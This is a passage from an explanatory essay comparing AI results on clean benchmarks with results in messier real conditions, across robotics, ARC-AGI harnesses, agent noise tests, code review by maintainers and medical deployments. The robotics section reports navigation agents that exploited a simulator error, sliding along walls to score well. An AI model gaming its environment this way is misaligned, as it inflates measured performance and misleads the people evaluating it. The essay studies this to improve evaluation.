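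Their conclusion also seems to contradict an earlier study. In 2020, Rohan Taori and colleagues tested 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions and found that robustness to artificial changes often brought little or no robustness to natural ones. But the two studies measured different things, because Taori and colleagues counted only robustness beyond what a classifier's ordinary accuracy would predict. A generally better model tends to do better in artificial fog, real fog and clear weather, which is enough to produce a high correlation across models of varied quality. A technique that specifically improves performance in artificial fog still may not help in real fog. The correlation is useful for choosing between existing models, while Taori and colleagues' result is more relevant to someone trying to make a model more robust.

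### Rankings that change with the task and the noise

Seismic processing shows how much agreement can vary within a single discipline. Exploration companies send sound waves into the ground and record the echoes, and software cleans up the recordings. In *SPBENCH*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested 24 neural-network methods across six of these processing tasks. For four of the tasks, they could compare synthetic data with field data, training the methods separately on each.

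| Job | τ between synthetic and field rankings | Change in scores on field data |
|---|---|---|
| Removing random noise | 0.73 | 70% of methods lost more than 1 decibel |
| Filling in missing recordings | 0.49 | Every method lost, typically 2.7 decibels |
| Removing waves that travel along the surface | 0.38 | – |
| Separating overlapping recordings | 0.24 | Every method gained, typically 5.6 decibels |

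Scores and rankings changed independently between synthetic and field data. Every method separated overlapping recordings better on field data, yet the two rankings agreed least on this task. The same method still led both, so a low τ does not always mean that the winner changes. When filling in missing recordings, none of the top three methods on synthetic data stayed in the top three on field data.

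The field data were only partly natural. For the first two jobs, Liu, Gao and colleagues added artificial noise to real recordings, or deleted parts of them, so that they would know the right answer. The difference between synthetic and field rankings therefore came mostly from the underlying recordings, not from the added noise or deletions.

The researchers also varied the strength of the damage while keeping the data synthetic. For random noise, the rankings at the weakest and strongest levels agreed at τ = 0.75. For surface waves, which form a strong pattern that overlaps the echoes, agreement was only 0.42. One network, ResUNet, fell from first place to seventh as these waves grew stronger. A method's rank on nearly clean data can therefore stay similar under strong random noise and still be a poor guide to how the method will handle patterned noise.

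The main comparisons between clean and realistic tests are easier to weigh side by side:

| Study | Clean or simulated test | Realistic test | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Artificial passages from Wikidata | SQuAD | τ = 0.86 |
| Zhang, Huang and colleagues | Generated pictures | Photographs | r = 0.79 and 0.85 |
| Agnihotri and colleagues | Artificial image damage | Bad weather and night | r = 0.69 to 0.86 |
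| Perrault and colleagues | Rendered work scenes | Photographs | ρ = 0.63 to 0.79 |
| Liu, Gao and colleagues | Synthetic recordings | Field recordings | τ = 0.24 to 0.73 |

The figures can't be compared directly, because τ is normally lower than r for the same data. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, an r of 0.85 corresponds to a τ of about 0.65. The best seismic result is therefore at least as strong as the result for generated pictures, despite the smaller number.

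### The same agent in a simulator and on a robot

Robotics allows the strictest form of the comparison, because researchers can test the same trained agent in a simulated room and then in the real one without retraining it. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) did this with nine navigation agents in *Sim2Real Predictivity*. They 3D-scanned a laboratory, recreated it in the Habitat simulator, and had each agent navigate to given points in both versions.

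They began with the simulator settings of a 2019 navigation contest. These were clean in that a command to move forward 25 centimetres moved the agent exactly that far unless it hit something. A real robot's wheels are less exact, so the same series of commands can leave it in very different places.

With the contest settings, success in the simulator barely predicted success on the robot (r = 0.18). A second score, which also rewards short routes, did better (r = 0.60). But ranking the agents by this score still put nine of the 36 pairs in a different order on the robot than in the simulator (τ = 0.5). The contest might have had a different winner if the organisers had held it in a real building.

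Kadian and colleagues attribute most of the gap to an error in the simulator's rules rather than to the missing noise. When a simulated agent ran into a wall at an angle, it slid along the surface instead of stopping. Agents trained in the simulator learned to exploit this by steering into obstacles and sliding round them, and some of their routes were shorter than the shortest path a solid object could take. The real robot stopped when it touched a wall, so sliding was a shortcut in the technical sense, a strategy that worked in the simulator but not in reality.

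After the researchers adjusted a few of the simulator's settings, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.84 for success and from 0.60 to 0.88 for the score that includes route length. The number of reversed pairs fell from nine to five. Nine agents are too few for a precise estimate, and a standard calculation gives a 95% interval of about 0.41 to 0.97 for the 0.84 correlation. The researchers also chose the settings to raise this correlation, so agents not used to choose them would provide a fairer test.

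They argue more broadly that a simulator should be trusted for predicting which agent does better, not for looking real. A later comparison supports this. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) examined components that turn camera images into a form a robot can use. Scores on CortexBench, a general collection of simulated tasks, had a correlation of −0.475 with results on real robots, so components that did better in simulation tended to do worse in reality. Simulations that copied the tasks and conditions of the real experiments gave a correlation of 0.895.

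In 2024, Xuanlin Li and colleagues took the same approach with robot arms. They released SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes that imitate particular real test set-ups. They matched the simulated arm's movements to the real arm's and placed photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects. The simulated results correlated strongly with real results for the control programs (called policies) they tested.

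Two simulator papers from 2026 report even closer agreement. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) compares simulated results for picking up objects with 752 real trials and finds correlations of r = 0.96 and ρ = 0.98. The correlations for opening and closing things are positive but less certain, because there were fewer real trials. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports r = 0.91 between simulated and real success rates on three tasks.

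The second figure should be read cautiously because it comes from only four policies, each tested at several levels of difficulty. If harder levels lower every policy's success rate in both simulation and reality, the two sets of rates will correlate even if the simulated results do not distinguish the policies. *WorldComposer* also reports that the policies ranked in the same order in both settings, which is more relevant, but four policies give only six pairs to compare.

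These high correlations show that a simulator can rank robots well after its makers have matched it to the place where the robots will work. They are weaker evidence for using a general-purpose simulator before anyone has run the real trials. Matching makes simulation less convenient, but a laboratory that has checked its simulator once can then use it for many comparisons with little extra effort.

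Such a check can go out of date because the correlation describes only the agents in the study. A stronger agent, or one trained for longer in the same simulator, may exploit a simulator error that none of the earlier agents used. Its simulated score would then rise without any improvement on the robot. Agents that developers have optimised hardest for the simulator are the most likely to find such an error, and they will often be at the top of the ranking. A laboratory that can run only a few real trials should therefore use them to test the leading agents, where a false gain would do the most damage.

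## Language models and agents on clean, distracting and messy tasks

Language models now get near-perfect scores on some clean benchmarks. Researchers have examined what those scores depend on and added noise to tasks that models could already do.

ARC-AGI-2 is one of the nearly solved benchmarks. It belongs to the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a series of puzzles that the ARC Prize foundation maintains. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the grids have up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, each puzzle has a different rule, and solving them requires only elementary knowledge. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper on the next test in the series, reports that people take about five minutes per puzzle on average.

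In May 2025 the best AI system solved 3.0% of these puzzles. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 92.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and 95.8% for GPT-6.2 in November. Anyone who cites a failure on a clean test therefore needs to say when it happened and which systems failed.

### One model with two scores

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with simple games. The player receives no instructions and has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. The benchmark is still clean, because the goal is definite and the same action in the same situation always has the same result.

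On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model's best score was 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and determines what the model sees, what it can remember and which tools it can use.

ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models. It carries only the model's own notes from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's maker designed. For Astra, it also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condensed the history when it grew too long (compaction).

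| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning setting at "none" than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. It also corrects a comparison that TNW and others had published between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement. ARC Prize's own results table lists 99.95% and 7.78% in one column without naming a harness.

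In July, OpenAI examined the effect of the harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, the score rose to 38.3% and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

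This complicates the diagnosis in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, which used recordings of games to identify three common failures. Models noticed what an action did without working out the general rule, mistook a game for another one they knew, or completed a level without learning how the game worked. Such recordings are an advantage of a clean test because researchers can inspect every move. But a player that forgets its reasoning after every move might also complete a level without learning the game. OpenAI's experiment used a later model, so it doesn't show how much of the earlier failure came from the harness.

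The Standard harness compares models under the same conditions, which ARC Prize argues a truly general system should cope with. The Provider Adapter harness is closer to how people use the products. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts general settings available to all customers but rejects a harness built for the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

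There is a good reason for his distinction. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a handmade harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The people who built the harness had done much of the generalising. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of about 99% on the public games with the underlying models unchanged. Its harness has the model write each game's rules as a program and test the program against what happens in the game. The score is self-reported, and the researchers reran low-scoring games with a second model and kept the better result.

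The scoring rule is another choice. Each level's score is calculated by dividing the reference player's number of actions by the AI's and squaring the result, up to a maximum of 100%. An AI that takes 20 actions where the reference player takes ten scores 25%. According to The Decoder, the reference player is the second-best of ten first-time players. People can solve every game, yet OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public set. In its September analysis, ARC Prize compared Astra with the median player who finished each level. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than that player on 96% of levels.

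Developers can also train for a benchmark's format without seeing its answers. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format became public, scored 30.2% in July, compared with a previous record of 7.8%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that its improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness, a private set of puzzle games. Opus 5 did well on a game with common mechanics but did worse than Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. These results are consistent with training on similar games, but they cannot show what Anthropic's training data contained.

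### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

A low score on a clean test can be misleading too. In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on four puzzles with adjustable difficulty. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is seven for three disks and 1,023 for ten.

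On easy puzzles, ordinary models did about as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning helped at medium difficulty, but beyond a certain level of difficulty both kinds of model failed completely. As they approached that level, reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi didn't prevent the failure. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not acquired general problem-solving skills.

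Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which named the AI model Claude Opus as an author. The reply made three objections:

- The models had to write out every move, and long solutions could exceed the permitted output.
- Some river-crossing puzzles had no solution, because six or more pairs cannot cross under the rules in a boat that holds three. The models still lost marks for failing to solve them.
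- When asked for a program that would print the moves, models could solve a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 15 disks.

Lawsen later said he had written the paper as a joke and that it contained mistakes. The objection about unsolvable puzzles is still correct, and anyone can check it mathematically.

The objection about output length explains less of the failures. If each move takes ten tokens and the limit is 64,000, the answer alone fits for up to 12 disks, which need 4,095 moves, but the models were already failing with fewer disks. Reasoning also uses some of the limit, so the exact point at which space runs out is uncertain.

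Small errors can also add up. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, it will complete a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with eight disks 77% of the time. With the same accuracy on each move, the figure falls to 36% with ten disks and below 2% with 12. But accumulated errors can't be the whole explanation either, because Shojaee and colleagues found that one model could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, yet went wrong after about four in a solvable river crossing that needed only 11.

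Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated two of the puzzles in July 2025. They asked for the Tower of Hanoi solution a few moves at a time, which should have kept the answers within the output limit, but the models still had trouble at around eight disks. When the river-crossing puzzles had solutions, the models succeeded with more than 100 pairs. The original paper had therefore found a real weakness on the Tower of Hanoi, but the weakness it reported on river crossings came from faulty questions.

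A program generated the puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking* and checked every move exactly. This made it possible to discover the mistake but did not prevent it. Before rejecting a model because of such a result, a tester should confirm that every item has a solution and that the model has enough room to write it.

### Noise from users and tools

For agents, the most direct test of noise is to take an existing task and interfere with it. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentNoiseBench*, did this for language-model agents that use software tools to serve a user. They studied records of real interactions and chose ten kinds of disturbance that were common and costly:

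| From the user | From the tools |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous instructions | Failed calls |
| Contradictory instructions | Incomplete responses |
| Irrelevant details | Irrelevant content |
| Changes of topic | False information |
| Questions that probe the agent's limits | Misleading content |

Distracting and messy tasks can include unclear success criteria, degraded inputs and irrelevant content. False information goes beyond noise in the strict sense, because it points towards a wrong answer.

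The researchers added the disturbances to samples from two benchmarks of interactive tasks, τ²-Bench and VitaBench, and added tool noise to questions that require searching for facts. They tested 24 models, although their results table has 25 rows, and ran each task four times. On average, models lost 20.8% of their accuracy. The loss was 24.1% on VitaBench, 21.2% on τ²-Bench and 16.8% on the search questions.

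Tool noise did more harm than user noise. A model can often use its general knowledge to work out what an unclear request means, but it has no way to know what is in a database that fails to respond. The most harmful tool noise was failed calls, while irrelevant or incomplete responses were fairly mild. The most harmful user noise was contradictions, while ambiguity did little harm. For most models, noise did more harm in the middle of a task than near the beginning or end.

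The published scores also show whether noise changed the order of the models. For τ²-Bench, the 25 rows form 300 pairs:

| Condition | Average success | Highest score | Pairs that reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 64% | Qwen3-Max, 87% | – |
| User noise | 56% | Qwen3-Max, 78% | 16 |
| Tool noise | 42% | GPT-5.2, 61% | 33 |

Kendall's τ, adjusted for ties, is about 0.87 between the clean and user-noise rankings and 0.74 between the clean and tool-noise rankings. The clean test therefore ranked the whole range of models quite well, but it was a poor guide to the order of the best ones. Among the nine models that scored at least 70% on the clean test, tool noise preserved the order of 17 pairs and reversed 13. Some of these reversals are probably due to chance, since scores typically varied by a few points between runs.

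Wang and colleagues also conclude that models with a reasoning mode were less robust in most settings, because they built elaborate explanations around the noise. Their main table only partly supports this. Under tool noise, reasoning models lost a smaller share of their average score than other models on τ²-Bench (31% against 38%) and VitaBench (20% against 26%), and a larger share only on the search questions (22% against 18%). The conclusion is based on a breakdown into narrower scenarios, which may explain why it differs from the table, but the evidence is too mixed to say that reasoning makes agents more fragile.

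The size of the losses depends heavily on how Wang and colleagues created the noise. They had a language model rewrite the users' messages and the tools' responses, following instructions optimised to lower a strong reference agent's performance as much as possible, though the tasks had to remain solvable.

### Irrelevant sentences in mathematics problems

Irrelevant content did limited harm in *AgentNoiseBench*, but studies using school mathematics problems have found much larger effects. Freda Shi and colleagues added irrelevant sentences to such problems in 2023. The best-known version of this test is from *GSM-Symbolic*, a 2024 paper in which Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple took problems from GSM8K and added a statement that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer.

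In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Adding irrelevant statements like the one about size lowered accuracy by 17.5 percentage points for o1-preview, OpenAI's best reasoning model at the time, and by 65.7 points for Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft.

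The detail about size doesn't affect the arithmetic, but school problems rarely mention a number for no reason. A pupil might also wonder whether small kiwis count, though the paper gave no human scores for comparison. Part of the fall in scores may therefore reflect a habit of using every number in the question, which usually works. The ordinary version of GSM8K cannot reveal this shortcut because nearly every number in it matters.

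Later studies used content that is harder to mistake for part of the question. In 2025, Meghana Rajeev and colleagues searched for sentences that would confuse reasoning models when added to any problem. Adding the remark that cats sleep for most of their lives more than doubled a model's chance of answering a mathematics problem wrongly. Good models make so few errors on such problems that they can still be highly accurate after their error rate doubles. The researchers also chose the sentences because they caused errors, so ordinary irrelevant remarks may do less harm.

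Minglai Yang and colleagues studied the effect systematically in the same year. They generated problems from known chains of calculation, so they could vary the number of necessary steps and the number of irrelevant facts separately. Models made more errors as the number of irrelevant facts grew, and errors increased faster in problems with more steps. Training on problems with many irrelevant facts made models more robust, including on problems unlike those in training.

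### METR's ratings of messy tasks

Failed tools and stray sentences are easy to add to an existing task, but other features of real work, such as having no reliable way to check a result, are harder to isolate. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, studied these harder features in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues. The paper compares AI success on a task with the time skilled people need to complete it.

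The researchers rated 97 tasks from one collection and seven from another on 16 "messiness factors". These included a changing environment, mistakes that cannot be undone, limited resources and having no way to verify the answer. A task scored one point for each factor it had. The average score was 3.2, and no task scored more than eight. The researchers estimated that writing a good research paper would score between nine and 15.

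AI agents did worse on messier tasks than task length predicted. Each extra point on the messiness rating was associated with a success rate about eight percentage points lower. Messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation in performance that length left unexplained. The researchers did not add messiness to otherwise identical tasks, so the messy tasks may have been harder in other ways that the ratings missed.

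Another result from the same study supports using clean tests. The researchers divided the tasks into a messier half and a less messy half, and successive models improved at a similar rate on both. A clean test could therefore overstate how much agents can do but still correctly show how quickly they are improving. However, the messier half was much tidier than most research or office work, and the similarity may not extend to tasks with 12 or 15 messy features.

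### Would a maintainer accept the code?

Automatic grading keeps a benchmark clean by leaving out human judgement. In August 2025, METR tested what this omits by giving 18 tasks from large open-source software projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed the projects' automatic tests about 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed passing code by hand and found that none of it could be added to the project without further work. Common problems included missing tests, poor documentation and untidy code.

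The evidence came from one model and a few difficult tasks, and METR's own staff reviewed the work. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports a larger study with reviewers from the projects. A pull request, or PR, is a proposed change to a project's code, and a maintainer is someone who decides whether to merge it (add it to the project).

Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes for 95 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. The changes came from five models released between 2024 and late 2025. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

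The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so their decisions included considerable noise. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would receive an adjusted score of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the automatic grader's scores were on average 24.2 percentage points higher than the maintainers'. The standard error was 2.7 points, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Without the adjustment, the difference was 34.9 points. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the automatic tests.

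The maintainers recorded why they rejected each change. Some changes failed to fix the problem or broke other code, which the automatic tests had missed. Others worked but were needlessly long or ignored the project's conventions. GPT-5 had more trouble with code quality than Anthropic's recent models, but a ranking based on the automatic tests would not show this difference because about as many of its changes passed.

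The faulty tests that OpenAI found in many SWE-bench tasks cannot explain most of this result, because tests that are too strict would make the automatic score too low. METR also had maintainers review changes that the automatic grader had rejected on 27 problems, and they found that it had rejected valid work on only one.

METR does not claim that the models could not produce acceptable code. Each model had a single attempt, whereas a human developer would normally respond to the maintainer's comments and try again. Better instructions might also have prevented many complaints about style. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* notes that the changes in such benchmarks came out of long discussions between contributors and maintainers. A benchmark that keeps the final tests but not the discussion leaves out part of the developer's work.

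The maintainers' scores improved 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the automatic ones, with a standard error of 5.5 points, which is weak evidence that clean tests exaggerate progress. The difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that had led the benchmark at their release. METR suggests that the lower acceptance rate makes it slightly less surprising that experienced developers worked more slowly with AI in its early 2025 trial.

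### Do benchmark scores measure general ability?

Fodor (2025), in *Line Goes Up?*, draws a broader conclusion from results of this kind. He argues that benchmark scores are poor evidence of general cognitive ability, even when the benchmark has no errors. He gives three main reasons.

Developers use benchmarks as targets, so they end up fitting training and design to them. Fodor compares this with coaching for an intelligence test, which raises the score but makes it a worse predictor of performance on other tasks. He also argues that few benchmark makers show that systems that do well on their questions also do well at useful work. A machine might be able to answer a question without the insight a person would need.

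His remaining reason is that models are fragile. In one study he cites, reordering the choices in multiple-choice questions changed accuracy by up to 25 percentage points. In another, GPT-4 scored close to 100% on some versions of a test of reasoning about other people's beliefs and zero on slightly different versions. Most of this evidence comes from models that are now several generations old, so it is more useful for showing that a model with a high score can still be fragile than for judging what current systems can do.

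Newer evidence supports his point about training. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of the model Olmo3 for exact copies of benchmark questions and for semantic duplicates, which have equivalent content in different words. They found exact copies of about half the logic puzzles in ZebraLogic and semantic duplicates of 78% of the programming problems in CodeForces. Ordinary filters search for matching strings of words, so they miss semantic duplicates.

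The researchers then trained Olmo3 further on duplicates of half the questions in a benchmark. For some benchmarks, scores rose by about 20% on both halves, but usually not on related benchmarks. The model had improved at one kind of test without gaining a wider ability. ZebraLogic's answers follow strictly from its clues, so a perfectly clean test can still have this problem.

The main reply to Fodor is that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. If each score reflected only preparation for one test, scores on very different tests should have little in common. Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto reported in 2024 that one underlying dimension accounted for about 80% of the variation between language models on a group of standard benchmarks. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI did a similar analysis in 2025 and also found a large general dimension. A smaller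 one distinguished models that were good at agent tasks but weaker at vision and mathematics, a pattern typical of Anthropic's Claude models.

This is good evidence against the idea that each benchmark measures an isolated trick, but it doesn't establish that the shared dimension is general ability in Fodor's sense. The analyses include weak and strong models, and such a wide range can inflate correlations. Larger training sets may also contain more duplicates of many benchmarks, which would raise their scores together. And if most of the benchmarks are clean, the shared dimension could partly be skill at well-specified tasks with definite answers.

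METR's study helps assess this last possibility because its maintainers judged the code on more than whether it passed a test. They accepted more changes from newer models, although far fewer than the automatic scores implied. In programming, higher benchmark scores therefore went with more useful work. Fodor is right that a score does not measure how much of a real job a system can do, but his evidence does not justify dismissing scores as evidence of wider ability.

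### How often the noise occurs

Experiments that add noise measure how much harm it does when it occurs. Every altered GSM8K problem had a distracting statement, so we can't learn from them how many real questions contain one. Wang and colleagues chose kinds of noise that were common in their records, but did not try to match how often each kind occurs or its usual severity. The maintainers in METR's study reviewed solutions to real problems, but only from three of the benchmark's 12 projects.

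The frequency can decide which model is the better choice. On τ²-Bench, Qwen3-Max succeeded 87% of the time without added noise and 56% with tool noise, while GPT-5.2 succeeded 81% and 61% of the time. If a share f of a company's tasks had tool noise of this kind, the two would be equally good when

0.87 − 0.31f = 0.81 − 0.20f,

which gives f ≈ 0.55. Qwen3-Max would be the better choice if fewer than 55% of the tasks were affected, and GPT-5.2 if more were. As with ambiguous requests, the company would have to check its own records to find out which applies.

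## What happened when systems left the laboratory

Studies of systems in use can reveal problems that no tester thought to add to a task. The most useful cases have two results to compare, one from an earlier controlled test and one from conditions closer to real use.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and eventually cause blindness. Thailand screens for this damage by photographing patients' eyes, but it has only about 1,500 eye doctors for roughly 4.5 million people with diabetes. Google developed a program to grade the photographs.

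*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) reports a test of the program on 25,326 stored photographs from the national screening programme. The program caught 97% of the photographs with serious damage (its sensitivity), against 74% for the nurses, technicians and doctors who normally did the grading. It correctly cleared 96% of the other photographs (its specificity), against 98% for the human graders.

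Both sensitivity figures were probably too high. Specialists had mainly rechecked photographs on which the program and the human grader disagreed, so they would have missed errors that both made. When the researchers estimated the effect of rechecking every photograph, sensitivity fell to 86% for the program and 61% for the human graders, which still left the program well ahead.

The test also left out 4,595 of 29,943 photographs, about 15%, because the program, the human grader or both judged them ungradable. The researchers acknowledged that this may have inflated the program's performance.

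Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that used the system. To maintain accuracy, the system rejected photographs below a certain quality. It rejected more than a fifth of them, because nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients whose photographs were rejected had to visit a specialist elsewhere on another day, even if the nurse had seen no sign of disease. The system also relied on remote servers, and one nurse reported that a slow connection had limited her clinic to ten patients in two hours. When the system worked, patients got results immediately, whereas eye doctors had usually taken one to two weeks.

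Refusals to grade can affect more patients than wrong grades do. Suppose 100 patients don't need a specialist, and the program correctly clears 96% of those it grades. If it grades all 100, it refers four unnecessarily. If it refuses to grade 21 and the clinic refers all of those, the total rises to about 24 unnecessary referrals.

The researchers could have found part of this problem with a simpler test that used only photographs. Their stored photographs included ungradable ones, so they could have counted each refusal as a referral, then tried a few hundred photographs from busy clinics to see whether the system refused more of them. But no collection of photographs, however noisy, would have revealed the slow connections or the burden of a second appointment. To find those, somebody had to take the system to a clinic, although a short visit to one or two might have been enough.

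The program's accuracy on patients held up fairly well. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* describes a later study at nine primary care sites, where the program caught 91.4% of sight-threatening cases with a specificity of 95.4%. Specialists who reviewed the same patients' photographs caught 84.8%, with a specificity of 95.5%. The study excluded patients whose eyes staff could not photograph, so these figures don't reflect every difficulty of screening. According to *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy* (2022), a commentary in *The Lancet Digital Health*, slow internet and camera problems still had no validated solutions.

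### COVID-19 detectors that relied on the source of the X-ray

Early in the pandemic, several research groups reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way to find out what such networks learn.

Their first collection combined 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients, taken from scientific papers and websites, with 112,120 X-rays of other patients from a single American hospital. Because the positive and negative cases came from entirely separate sources, any consistent difference between the sources, even one irrelevant to medicine, predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

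The networks did very well on new X-rays from the same collection but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. DeGrave and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1, so a nearly perfect network that loses half its advantage over guessing falls to about 0.75.

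The researchers first ruled out some other explanations. Simpler models had the same problem. The drop also persisted when they counted Spanish X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, so patients with normal-looking lungs were not the cause.

The researchers then used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most influence a network's answer. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the edges of the picture and the markers that label the left or right side of the body. As a second check, the researchers trained another program to make negative X-rays look positive. It altered the lungs in medically plausible ways, but it often altered the markers and edges too.

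A controlled experiment on a single pair of X-rays, one positive and one negative, confirmed that the markers mattered. When the researchers swapped the markers and left the lungs unchanged, the network's estimated odds of COVID-19 for the negative X-ray rose about a million-fold. Only about four of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size raised the odds more.

Unlike the shortcuts that experimenters plant, this one came from the realistic data. Collecting X-rays from a single region did not solve the problem, because networks trained on the Spanish collection also did well on its own test images and badly on the other collection. Even a test at a new hospital can miss a shortcut. Patients were positioned differently in positive and negative cases, in a similar way in both collections, so shortcuts may also explain some of the performance that remained in the external test.

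*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes a more systematic check. The researchers built programs that each detect one kind of shortcut, and certified them in controlled tests before applying them to real collections. They found shortcuts based on sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three collections may still contain other kinds of shortcuts.

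The X-ray results come from tests on other hospitals' images, so they don't show that patients were harmed. In an account by the Allen School (2021), the computer science school where the researchers worked, DeGrave said clinical use of such models was probably rare or nonexistent. At least one, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, but it was unclear whether doctors used it to treat patients.

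### Medical advice through a conversation

In a 2025 preprint that *Nature Medicine* later published, Andrew Bean and colleagues tested whether language models help the public make medical decisions. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, each describing a person with symptoms. The researchers asked 1,298 people in the United Kingdom to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from treating themselves at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group whose members could use any method they normally would at home.

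| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The people using the models did no better than the control group on either measure.

Information got lost in both directions between participants and models. Participants often left out important symptoms. One person with a scenario about gallstones mentioned severe stomach pain after a takeaway meal but not where the pain was, and the model suggested indigestion. Participants also failed to use good suggestions. GPT-4o mentioned at least one relevant condition in about 66% of its conversations, but far fewer participants included one in their final answer. The models usually suggested several conditions, some of them wrong, and participants had to work out which to believe.

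Ambiguous requests had done little harm in the experiments that added noise to agents' tasks, but a model can't take into account a symptom that nobody has mentioned.

Bean and colleagues also tried using another language model to play the patient, as a cheaper substitute for human participants. These simulated patients did better than the real participants, and their results poorly predicted how people would do with each model. A test that includes a conversation can therefore still miss the difficulties people have in conversation.

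The participants were acting out scenarios and were not ill, so the study is a controlled experiment with realistic users rather than a record of ordinary use. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. But the study shows that a model's score on complete descriptions can be a poor predictor of how much it will help a person.

### Experienced developers in their own projects

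Early experiments with AI programming tools found large gains. Sida Peng and colleagues asked programmers to build a simple web server, and those with an AI assistant finished 56% faster. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) points out that this task was unlike most programming work and probably similar to much of the model's training data.

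For a trial at METR, researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 tasks they wanted to complete, and the researchers randomly chose whether to allow AI on each one. Developers took 19% longer on the tasks where they could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had reduced it by 20%.

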